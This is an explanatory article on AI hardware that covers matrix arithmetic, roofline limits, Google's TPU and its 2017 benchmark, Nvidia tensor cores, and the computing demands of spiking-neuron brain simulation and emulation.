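# Specialised hardware for neural networks, general GPUs and brain emulation

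## What do neural networks and brains ask of a computer?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, into another, such as the odds that the photograph shows a cat. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. A large network has billions of them. Most networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that do many calculations in parallel and were originally designed to draw images. Others run on dedicated chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design almost exclusively for neural networks. Engineers call both kinds of chip accelerators because they take over heavy calculations from a computer's main processor.

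Artificial neural networks took their name and a few early ideas from the brain. Some researchers try to copy the brain far more closely, by building neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, or by writing computer models of real nervous systems. Their most ambitious goal is whole-brain emulation, a model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing what causes it. A neural network and a model of a brain both consist of simple units joined by weighted connections, but they use a computer's arithmetic units and memory very differently.

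### Weighted sums and matrices

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Without a step like this, two layers in a row could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

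Take a layer with two units and feed it two inputs, each a pair of numbers.

| Input | Unit A (weights 2 and −1) | Unit B (weights 1 and −2) | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 2×3 − 1×4 = 2 | 1×3 − 2×4 = −5 | 2, 0 |
| 5, 1 | 2×5 − 1×1 = 9 | 1×5 − 2×1 = 3 | 9, 3 |

If each input is a row of one 2-by-2 grid and each unit's weights are a column of another, the four sums are the matrix product of the two grids. Computing it takes eight multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each of the four weights is used twice, once for each input.

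In general, a layer with D inputs and F units, applied to B examples at once, needs B×D×F multiply-accumulates, usually counted as 2×B×D×F operations. A deep-learning model is essentially a series of matrix multiplications, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Jacob Austin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025). That holds for the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Layers of the kind just described account for about two thirds of a transformer's weights and about the same share of its arithmetic, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Most of the rest is attention, which relates each token (a word or fragment of a word) to the earlier ones, again mainly through matrix multiplication.

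### Training, inference and number formats

During training, the network processes examples, a program measures the error in its outputs, and a backward pass through the layers calculates how much each weight contributed to that error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the cycle. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3×10²³ operations. Inference is the use of the finished network, with its weights fixed. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), training needs a short total time across many chips and memory for the intermediate results that the backward pass uses, while inference needs a short delay for each request and high total throughput.

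A language model does inference in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt in parallel, then generates its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, it keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, and reads it at every step.

Both stages depend on how many bits the computer uses for each number. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights occupies 280 gigabytes (GB) at 32 bits, 140 GB at 16, 70 GB at 8 and 35 GB at 4, though *How To Scale Your Model* allows 45 GB for the 4-bit version. Arithmetic is also faster with shorter numbers. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* page lists 2,307 trillion operations a second for the Ironwood chip at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits.

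Storing a network's numbers in fewer bits means rounding them. Patel and Singh report that one method, GPTQ, stores each weight in three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. The values passed between layers are harder to compress. In models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few channels carry values about a hundred times larger than is typical, and an 8-bit scale wide enough for those leaves too few steps for the rest. Engineers either keep these channels at higher precision or scale their values down and increase the corresponding weights to compensate.

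### Three kinds of processor

The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer has relatively few cores, each able to run its own program, and uses much of its circuitry to manage instructions and keep recently used data nearby. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units. It runs them in groups, typically of 32, that apply the same instruction to different numbers. Recent GPUs also contain tensor cores, which multiply small matrices with a single instruction.

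Dedicated chips give up more flexibility. Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs). *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a TPU's main component as a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 multiply-accumulate units that pass numbers to their neighbours, so that each number fetched from memory is used in many calculations. One small control unit directs four such grids and 2,048 further arithmetic units. Having so little control circuitry saves space and energy, but makes the chip poor at tasks whose steps depend on the data.

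### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

Fast arithmetic is of little use if the numbers arrive late, and moving them takes energy. Patel and Singh put the energy of one 64-bit read from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the processor. Those figures are old, from a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, but the gap has not closed as fast as arithmetic circuits have improved.

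Two quantities determine which resource runs out first. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read or write each second. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves. The roofline rule, which the computer scientists Williams, Waterman and Patterson devised, combines them:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

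On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises to a corner, where intensity equals peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, and then runs flat. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits speed and arithmetic units sit idle. The figures below are for 16-bit arithmetic, except the CPU figure, which is a round-number illustration from *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026).

| Processor | Peak arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Operations per byte at the corner |
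|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative CPU | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 0.82 | 240 |
| Nvidia H100 GPU | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 2,307 | 7.38 | 313 |

The CPU's low corner is no advantage. Its memory is 67 times slower than the H100's, and its arithmetic is slower still.

Programs differ just as widely. Multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers item by item and adding up the results takes about half an operation per byte, however long the lists are, because each number is good for one multiplication only. In a matrix multiplication, each weight serves every example in the batch. How To Scale Your Model works out the intensity for 16-bit numbers as

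B×D×F ÷ (B×D + D×F + B×F)

When B is much smaller than D and F, as it usually is in a transformer, this comes to roughly B. As a rule of thumb, a TPU v5e reaches its peak speed when it processes more than about 240 tokens at once, and a GPU when it processes nearer 300. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the TPU's threshold drops to 120 because each weight takes half as long to read.

### One user, and then a hundred

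A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB. To generate one token for one user, a chip must read all the weights, which takes a hundredth of a second at a bandwidth of 7 terabytes (TB) a second. The user therefore gets at most about 100 tokens a second.

Ironwood comes close to this case, with 7.38 TB a second of memory bandwidth and enough memory for the whole model. Reading the weights takes 9.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, two operations per weight, takes about 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would produce tokens almost no faster for the user.

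One way around the limit is to split the model across several chips, which can read their parts at the same time. Another is to use a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights. Software can also draft several tokens with little computation and have the large model check them in one pass.

Real systems may also fall well short of the speed their memory allows. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving a single user on four Nvidia GPUs. In the main test, the L4, a modest card, reached about 81% of the speed its memory allows, while the H100, with eleven times the L4's bandwidth, reached 27%. Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the CPU takes to launch the many small programs that make up each step, a delay that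 is hardly noticeable on a slow GPU. Launching the programs all together sped up the H100 by 26% and the L4 by 3%, which fits this explanation. But launch time cannot account for the whole shortfall, because the improved H100 still took 11.8 milliseconds a step against a theoretical minimum of about 4.

Batching changes the economics because one reading of the weights can serve many users. If weights were the only data, Ironwood could generate tokens for about 310 users in the 9.5 milliseconds it needs for one. But each user also has a key-value cache, and nobody else can share it. For LLaMA 3-70B, a model from Meta, How To Scale Your Model calculates a cache of 160 kibibytes per token at 8 bits, or about 1.3 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Applying the roofline rule to Ironwood gives these upper limits:

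| Users served together | Data read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 103 | 103 |
| 32 | 113 GB | 65 | about 2,100 |
| 100 | 204 GB | 36 | about 3,600 |

Serving a hundred users at once produces 35 times the output of serving one, but each user waits almost three times as long per token. A hundred users fill the memory, yet the chip is still below its arithmetic peak because the caches add bytes to read without adding much calculation. By contrast, prompt processing and training can keep the arithmetic units busy, because an 8,000-token prompt is already a large batch, as are the examples in a training run.

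### Spiking neurons

Units in an artificial network have no sense of time: numbers go in and numbers come out. A nerve cell builds up electrical charge and sends a brief pulse, a spike, when its voltage crosses a threshold. The simplest widely used model of this is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives from a circuit with a capacitor, which stores the charge, and a resistor, through which it leaks away:

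τ × du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current and R the resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. The model omits the spike's shape, on the reasoning that a given neuron's spikes all look alike and so only their timing can carry information.

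*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models the fruit fly's brain using neurons with a resting and reset voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 millivolts and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input that would raise the voltage by 10 millivolts if there were no threshold brings it to −49.8 after 5 milliseconds, −48.1 after 10 and −45.7 after 20. The voltage crosses the threshold at 24.1 milliseconds. The neuron then spikes, returns to −52, stays there for 2.2 milliseconds and starts again, which makes about 38 spikes a second. With an input that would raise the voltage by only 6 millivolts, the voltage levels off at −46 and the neuron never fires.

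Simulating a single neuron takes little computation, but the connections between neurons are difficult to handle. Researchers can write a connectome, the map of a nervous system's neurons and their links, as a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron, but nearly all the entries are zero. The fly model has 127,400 neurons, so a full matrix would have 16 billion entries, while the fly's brain has only some 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. For the human cortex, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) gives about 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so at most about one entry in a million would be nonzero.

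Activity is also sparse. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the fly model's sugar-sensing neurons, between 45 and 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded, depending on the strength of the stimulus. A neuron's connections need computation only when it spikes. The computer must then look up the neuron's targets, which may be anywhere in memory, and update each of them after a short delay. Nobody can know beforehand which neurons will fire, so the computer cannot schedule this work in advance as it can for a matrix multiplication.

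GPUs gain little from the zeros that silent neurons produce. In *Collapse or Preserve*, Qin (2026) tried five ways of skipping silent neurons in a spiking network on an Apple GPU. Two gave modest speed-ups for reasons unrelated to the zeros, and the other three were slower than doing every multiplication. The GPU's lanes work in lockstep in groups of 32, so a group can skip a step only if all 32 inputs are silent. When each neuron has a 10% chance of firing, that happens 3.5% of the time.

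The result depends heavily on that 10%. If 455 neurons out of 127,400 were active at random, the same formula would let the GPU skip 89% of the groups. The GPU would still have to make scattered memory reads, which caused one of Qin's methods to fail. This is why neuromorphic chips have circuits that route individual spikes.

### Simulation and emulation

A computer model can resemble a brain in what it does or in how it does it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two using definitions from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail.

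A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

In September 2026, after the release of a new fly connectome, videos of a "fly brain" playing the video game Beat Saber spread online. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined such projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and found that some had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome. In those cases, he writes, the connectome "is beside the point". Playing well is not evidence that such a system works like a fly's brain.

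A model can be an emulation and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues measure accuracy separately, and they reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain. The phrase "at a chosen level" also leaves open how much detail an emulation needs. A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong or how slow each synapse is, and no one yet knows which such details an emulation can leave out.

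The level chosen affects how large a computer is needed. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, using models that treat each cell as a single point or as five connected compartments. The whole brain needs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second and 1 to 2 TB of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU can calculate that fast, but it holds only 288 GB, so the model has to be split across several. Spikes must then travel between chips. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* reports that this traffic is the main bottleneck in large simulations that run across many machines, whether those machines use CPUs or GPUs.

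## Why can a dedicated chip beat a general one?

Matrix multiplication is so regular that a chip built for it can leave out most of the machinery of a general processor. To add two numbers, an ordinary processor reads an instruction, decodes it, checks whether it depends on earlier ones, fetches the two numbers from small stores called registers, adds them and writes back the result. The addition uses almost none of the energy. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) puts a 32-bit addition at 0.063 picojoules on a 28-nanometre chip. A complete add instruction on the ARM A-15, a processor from the same manufacturing generation, uses more than 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much.

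Google built its first TPU to remove that overhead for neural networks. It designed the chip in 15 months, after forecasting that voice search could double the load on its data centres, and began installing it there in 2015. The chip handled inference only. It ran at 700 megahertz, drew about 40 watts under load and sat on a card in an ordinary server, whose CPU sent it instructions. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the design and compares it with the CPU and GPU that Google was using at the time.

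### A multiplication in the systolic array

Most of the TPU's arithmetic happens in a systolic array of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell holds one weight. On every clock cycle, it takes a number from the cell to its left and a running total from the cell above, multiplies the number by its weight and adds the product to the total. It then passes the number to the right and the new total down.

The two-unit layer from the previous section fits an array of two rows and two columns. Column A holds unit A's weights, 2 and −1, and column B holds unit B's, 1 and −2. The inputs are again (3, 4) and (5, 1). The first number of each input enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one cycle later, when the total from the row above arrives.

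| Cycle | A, top (weight 2) | B, top (weight 1) | A, bottom (weight −1) | B, bottom (weight −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×2 = 6 | | | |
| 2 | 5×2 = 10 | 3×1 = 3 | 6 − 4×1 = 2 | |
| 3 | | 5×1 = 5 | 10 − 1×1 = 9 | 3 − 4×2 = −5 |
| 4 | | | | 5 − 1×2 = 3 |

The bottom row outputs totals of 2 and −5 for the first input and 9 and 3 for the second, as before. A separate unit then turns the −5 into zero. The array has done eight multiply-accumulates after reading only four input numbers, and it wrote no running totals to memory.

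In the full-size array, each input number is read once and used by 256 cells, and each total collects 256 products before it leaves. An input of 256 numbers takes 511 cycles to pass through, but a new one can enter on every cycle, so the array still finishes 256 totals per cycle. At two operations per cell per cycle and 700 million cycles a second, the array performs 92 trillion operations a second. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) compares the waves of data to blood pumped by the heart, which is where the word "systolic" comes from.

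A dedicated chip saves energy by reusing each byte it reads. According to estimates in a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reading four bytes from a large on-chip memory takes 50 picojoules, while an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit addition together take 0.3 (Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*). Reading one byte therefore takes about 40 times as much energy as using it. If the chip uses that byte 256 times, the read takes only 0.05 picojoules per use, well below the energy of the arithmetic.

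A larger array would not necessarily be faster. One of Google's networks had matrices of 600 by 600. Software had to cut each one into nine tiles to fit the 256 by 256 array, which left the last row and column of tiles partly empty. Loading and processing the nine tiles took 18 microseconds. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512 by 512 array would need only four tiles but take 32 microseconds, because each tile would take four times as long and have more empty space.

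### Control, numbers, memory and timing

The array needs very few instructions. A single 12-byte instruction can send a batch of 200 inputs through it, which takes 13 million multiply-accumulates. Control logic therefore takes up only 2% of the TPU's die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, while arithmetic takes up 30% and data buffers 37%. The whole die is at most half the size of the CPU's. Size strongly affects price, since big dies are more likely to contain a defect. Sato and Young use the rule of thumb that cost rises with the cube of the area, so a die half as big costs about an eighth as much.

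Using numbers with fewer bits saves more space. The K80, the Nvidia GPU in Google's comparison, had 2,496 units for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, in which the computer stores a number's digits and its scale separately. The TPU had 65,536 units for 8-bit integers. Multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them takes a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area. The TPU could handle 16-bit integers, but at a quarter of its full speed. Training then relied on floating-point numbers, so Google kept buying GPUs for it.

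CPUs and GPUs rely on caches, which automatically keep recently used data on the chip whether or not the program will need it again. The order of a neural network's calculations is known in advance, so the TPU leaves the choice of what to keep on the chip to the compiler, the software that translates a network into instructions. The compiler places the results of each layer in a 24-mebibyte buffer on the chip, where the next layer can read them, and requests weights from the separate memory chips ahead of time. This simplifies the hardware but makes more work for programmers. Google's software used the entire buffer for the first 18 months, until an improved allocator fitted the largest of the six networks in the study into 14 mebibytes.

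A chip also takes nearly the same time for every run if it has no caches and no circuits that guess what a program will do next. That mattered to Google because its users were waiting for answers. For one network, MLP0, the developers required 99% of requests to finish within 7 milliseconds. The K80 could process 36,465 requests a second in batches of 64, but this exceeded the time limit. To meet it, the K80 had to use batches of 16, which reduced its speed to 13,461 requests a second. The TPU reached 225,000 within the limit and 280,000 without it. The limit therefore raised the TPU's lead on this network from about 8 times to 17. Predictability explains only part of this increase, since a faster chip can also process a bigger batch in 7 milliseconds.

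### The 2017 benchmark

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks from Google's services, which made up 95% of the inference work on its TPUs. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), made of layers like the one in the example above. Two were LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. The last two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small set of weights across an image or a game board. One of the CNNs came from AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go.

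The comparison chips were an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and the K80, which has two dies on each card. The speeds below are per die and account for the time the server's CPU spent running the accelerator.

| Network | Share of TPU use | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU | Share of TPU's peak reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% with MLP1 | 41.0 | 16.7 | 13% |
| MLP1 | | 18.5 | 60.0 | 11% |
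| LSTM0 | 29% with LSTM1 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 4% |
| LSTM1 | | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3% |
| CNN0 | 5% with CNN1 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 93% |
| CNN1 | | 71.0 | 26.3 | 15% |

On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. These averages are the basis for the paper's summary figure of "15X - 30X". The speedup varied a great deal between networks, and on LSTM1 the TPU was no faster than the GPU.

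The other well-known result, that the TPU performs 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt, comes from weighted averages of 29 against the GPU and 83 against the CPU. These fall to 16 and 34 when the host server's power is included. The CPU was also at a disadvantage because it ran the networks in floating point. When Google rewrote one of them to use 8-bit integers, the CPU ran it about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on all six would have cut the TPU's advantage over the CPU from between 41 and 83 times to between 12 and 24. The lower figure in each range is an average that gives every network equal weight.

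The TPU used power inefficiently at low load. When running CNN0 at 10% of full load, it drew 88% of its full-load power, compared with 66% for the GPU and 56% for the CPU. The designers had left out many energy-saving features to meet their schedule.

Memory bandwidth limited four of the six networks, the MLPs and LSTMs. The TPU could read only 34 gigabytes of weights a second, about a fifth of the K80's rate. Keeping the array busy took about 1,350 multiply-accumulates per byte of weights, or 2,700 operations as the previous section counts them. MLP0 ran in batches of 200, so it used each weight for 200 inputs. By the roofline rule, that limited it to 15% of peak speed, and it reached 13%.

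Jouppi and colleagues also modelled a TPU with the K80's type of memory. On a weighted average, it ran the networks 3.9 times as fast as the original, or 3.2 times after allowing for delays in communicating with the host. Increasing the clock speed by 50% while keeping the original memory made almost no difference.

### Nvidia's objection

The K80 belonged to Nvidia's Kepler generation. By April 2017, when Google published its results, Nvidia had released two newer generations, Maxwell and Pascal. Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, said that Kepler dated from 2009, before the original research on deep learning with GPUs, and was meant for scientific computing (The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*).

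Google's researchers compared only machines that the company could sensibly have bought and installed in 2015. They also required error protection for memory both on and off the chip, which excluded Maxwell. The P40, a Pascal card with 8-bit arithmetic, was not yet available in early 2015.

Nvidia replied with a chart in which the P40 handled twice as many inferences a second as the TPU, with a response limit of 10 milliseconds. That factor of two is doubtful, because Nvidia may have combined results from different networks. On GoogLeNet, an image network, Nvidia found the P40 up to 26 times as fast as the K80, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU*. Google's equal-weight average put the TPU at 13 times the K80, and dividing 26 by 13 gives two. But the TPU was between 1 and 60 times as fast as the K80, depending on the network. The P40 also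 had a power rating of 250 watts, against 75 for the TPU, so even if it was twice as fast, it did less work per watt.

Still, Nvidia had a point. The 2015 machines were the right ones for judging Google's decision, but the K80 was a poor stand-in for GPUs in general. At peak speed, the TPU did 66 times as many operations per watt of rated power as a K80 die, but only 6.5 times as many as the P40. Part of the P40's improvement came from a newer manufacturing process, which Tom's Hardware credits with roughly doubling performance per watt. Much of the rest came from 8-bit arithmetic, which a GPU can support while remaining a general chip.

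### How tensor cores work

Nvidia then made each instruction do more. The tensor cores of its V100 GPU, released in 2017, multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add the product to a third matrix of 32-bit numbers. Each of the 16 results is a sum of four products, so one instruction performs 64 multiply-accumulates. An ordinary multiply-add instruction performs one for each number it produces.

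Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching the numbers it works on takes about 30 picojoules. The table shows the ratio of that overhead to the energy of the arithmetic, and its share of the total energy.

| Instruction | Multiply-accumulates | Energy of arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 2000% | 95% |
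| 16-bit product of two four-number lists | 4 | 6 | 500% | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix (tensor core) | 64 | 110 | 27% | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix (tensor core) | 512 | 160 | 19% | 16% |

Dally's slide gives overheads of 2000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The last two appear to be shares of the total, while the first two are relative to the arithmetic alone. The Stanford CS149 lecture *Hardware Specialization* (2025) gives 27% for the 16-bit matrix instruction. Either way, the overhead for each multiply-accumulate drops from 30 picojoules to about half a picojoule.

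These are estimates for a 45-nanometre process, not measurements of a V100. They also assign 30 picojoules to every instruction, although the 16-bit matrix instruction fetches 48 numbers and the simple multiply-add fetches three. This may overstate the tensor core's efficiency.

Dally and colleagues calculated from similar data that arithmetic accounts for 77% of the energy of the 16-bit matrix instruction and 87% of the energy of the 8-bit one. They concluded that a dedicated chip such as the TPU could save at most 23% of the energy of the core multiplication at 16 bits and 13% at 8 bits. A saving of 23% would allow about 30% more work per joule.

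The limit doesn't apply to the whole chip. The article acknowledges that a dedicated chip may also be better at keeping data close to the arithmetic and moving it around. A GPU's die is also larger and more expensive because it includes circuits that matrix multiplication never uses. Memory can use more area and power than arithmetic. In EIE, a dedicated chip design that Dally and Han worked on, memory took up 93% of the area and 60% of the power.

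Dally works for Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, so his estimates need an outside check. His article provides a partial one, using published results for ResNet-50, an image network. Goya, a dedicated chip from the start-up Habana, processed 150 images a second per watt, and Nvidia's T4 GPU processed 70.6. Goya was therefore 2.1 times as efficient, a much larger gap than Dally's estimate of 23%. The article attributes the gap to Goya's lower-power memory and says that the two chips' arithmetic was almost equally efficient. If so, his estimate was about right for the multiplication but left out the difference in memory, which mattered more.

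The same article reports that a dedicated chip for comparing gene sequences did 64 times as much work per watt as the V100, a GPU with no suitable instruction or special circuits for that task.

### What remains of the gap

Later GPUs took the same approach much further. On Hopper, Nvidia's 2022 generation, one instruction can multiply a 64-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-256 one, according to *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025). This takes 262,144 multiply-accumulates, and four groups of 32 threads have to coordinate to issue the instruction. The next generation, Blackwell, removed this requirement, and *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that a single matrix instruction finished 2.9 to 11.2 times faster in its tests.

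Hopper also has a unit that copies blocks of data in the background when a program requests it, much as the first TPU fetched its weights in advance. Most of a GPU's arithmetic speed now comes from its specialised parts. According to Stanford CS149, the H100's ordinary units can perform 134 trillion 16-bit operations a second, less than a seventh of the speed of its tensor cores.

Dally calculates that the inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2023. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, better manufacturing only 2.5, and skipping some multiplications by zero 2. The first TPU had also used shorter number formats and complex instructions, which together account for a factor of 200 in the GPU's improvement.

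*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that most accelerators now have systolic arrays, either from the start or as a later addition. The article opens with the first TPU's 30-fold and 80-fold advantages in performance per watt, but those figures compare a 2015 chip with its competitors at the time.

No single ratio can sum up the gap today, because a measured difference in speed between a TPU and a GPU may owe as much to software and the links between chips as to the design of the chip. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded in detail how language models ran on Google's TPU v6e and Nvidia's A100. On identical hardware, one training program ran up to three times slower than another, even with the best settings they found for each. They also estimated that doubling the bandwidth of the links between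 chips would speed up small and medium workloads far more on the TPUs than on the GPUs.

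## How has demand from machine learning changed chip design?

Researchers first ran neural networks on graphics chips because the chips were cheap, already on sale and good at doing the same calculation many times at once. By 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Google were designing the number formats, memory and links of their biggest chips largely to suit neural networks.

### Borrowed graphics chips

In 2009, training a large network on a CPU could take weeks, so researchers kept their networks small. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) lists four recent networks with between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights and describes how to train one with 100 million. It compares training on a GeForce GTX 280, a desktop graphics card with 240 cores and 1 GB of memory, with training on the dual-core CPU in the same computer.

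The graphics card trained the networks 12 to 72 times as fast as the CPU, with the greatest gain for the largest matrices. For a network with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. A second network design, which split each image into patches and so used many small matrices, ran only about ten times as fast on the card as on the CPU.

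Moving data was already the main difficulty. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a graphics card took about 20 milliseconds, 99.5% of which was spent copying data to and from the computer's main memory. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent it examples in large batches.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with AlexNet, a network they had trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The whole network did not fit in one card's 3 GB of memory, so they split it between the two cards.

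Google was still using CPUs for very large networks in 2012. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes training a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines, with 16,000 cores in total. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Catanzaro, 2013) reported training networks of that size in a couple of days on three GPU servers. Neither the differences between the networks nor the higher price of a GPU server comes close to explaining the drop from 1,000 machines to three.

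### Voice search and the first TPU

Google had discussed installing GPUs or custom chips in its data centres since 2006. It decided against them because the few programs that could use such chips could run almost free on spare servers. Jouppi and colleagues write that Google changed its mind in 2013, when a projection showed that it would have to double its data centres if each user did three minutes of voice search a day and neural networks did the speech recognition. Meeting that demand with CPUs would have been very expensive.

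Google wanted an inference chip quickly, with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same cost. It had one in use 15 months later. To reduce the risk of delays, engineers put the chip on a plug-in card instead of building it more closely into the server. They also left out circuits for skipping zeros to save time.

The designers also wanted the chip to suit the networks of 2015 and later, though they did not yet know what those would be. Voice search had justified the chip, but by July 2016 TPUs were also helping to rank search results and translate text.

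### Where a thousandfold speed-up came from

Nvidia adapted its GPUs over several generations. Dally gives these peak inference speeds for single chips:

| GPU | Trillion operations a second | Gain over previous chip | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | | 32-bit arithmetic |
| M40 | 6.84 | 1.7× | |
| P100 | 21.2 | 3.1× | 16-bit arithmetic |
| V100 | 125 | 5.9× | Tensor cores |
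| Q8000 | 261 | 2.1× | 8-bit tensor cores |
| A100 | 1,248 | 4.8× | Skipping zeros |
| H100 (2023) | 4,000 | 3.2× | 8-bit floating point |

Dally's four factors, mentioned in the previous section, account for the whole rise (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000). On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, shorter number formats contributed 40% of the growth, instructions that do more work 37%, manufacturing 13% and skipping zeros 10%. Manufacturing moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one over the period. With only the 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing, the 2023 chip would have managed about 10 trillion operations a second.

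The factor of 2.5 probably understates what smaller transistors made possible. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and the K20X about 7 billion, and some of the extra transistors went into the matrix units, whose gains Dally credits to better instructions. Power also roughly tripled, from 235 watts to 700. Dally doesn't list power separately, so his other factors must include its effect.

The thousandfold figure is also a peak that few programs reach. To get the last factor of two, programmers must set two of every four weights to zero. Without this, the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations a second, about 500 times the K20X's. Programs that still need 32-bit numbers don't get the thousandfold gain either. But the figure excludes gains from software, which Dally says made the same A100 chips up to 2.5 times faster at training benchmarks over two and a half years.

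### What large language models needed

Large language models made memory as important as arithmetic. According to Dally, one copy of GPT-4's weights took up 20 GPUs in 2023. Engineers can give each GPU different layers or divide each matrix among several GPUs, but either way the GPUs must keep exchanging results. The H100 has 18 ports for this, with a combined speed of 900 gigabytes a second, about a quarter of the speed of its memory. Switches can connect up to 256 GPUs through these ports.

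The figures for the next generations show what Nvidia chose to improve. They come from *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) and are in trillions of operations a second, except in the last row.

| | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
| 8-bit floating point | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
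| 8-bit integer | 4,500 | 150 | 250 |
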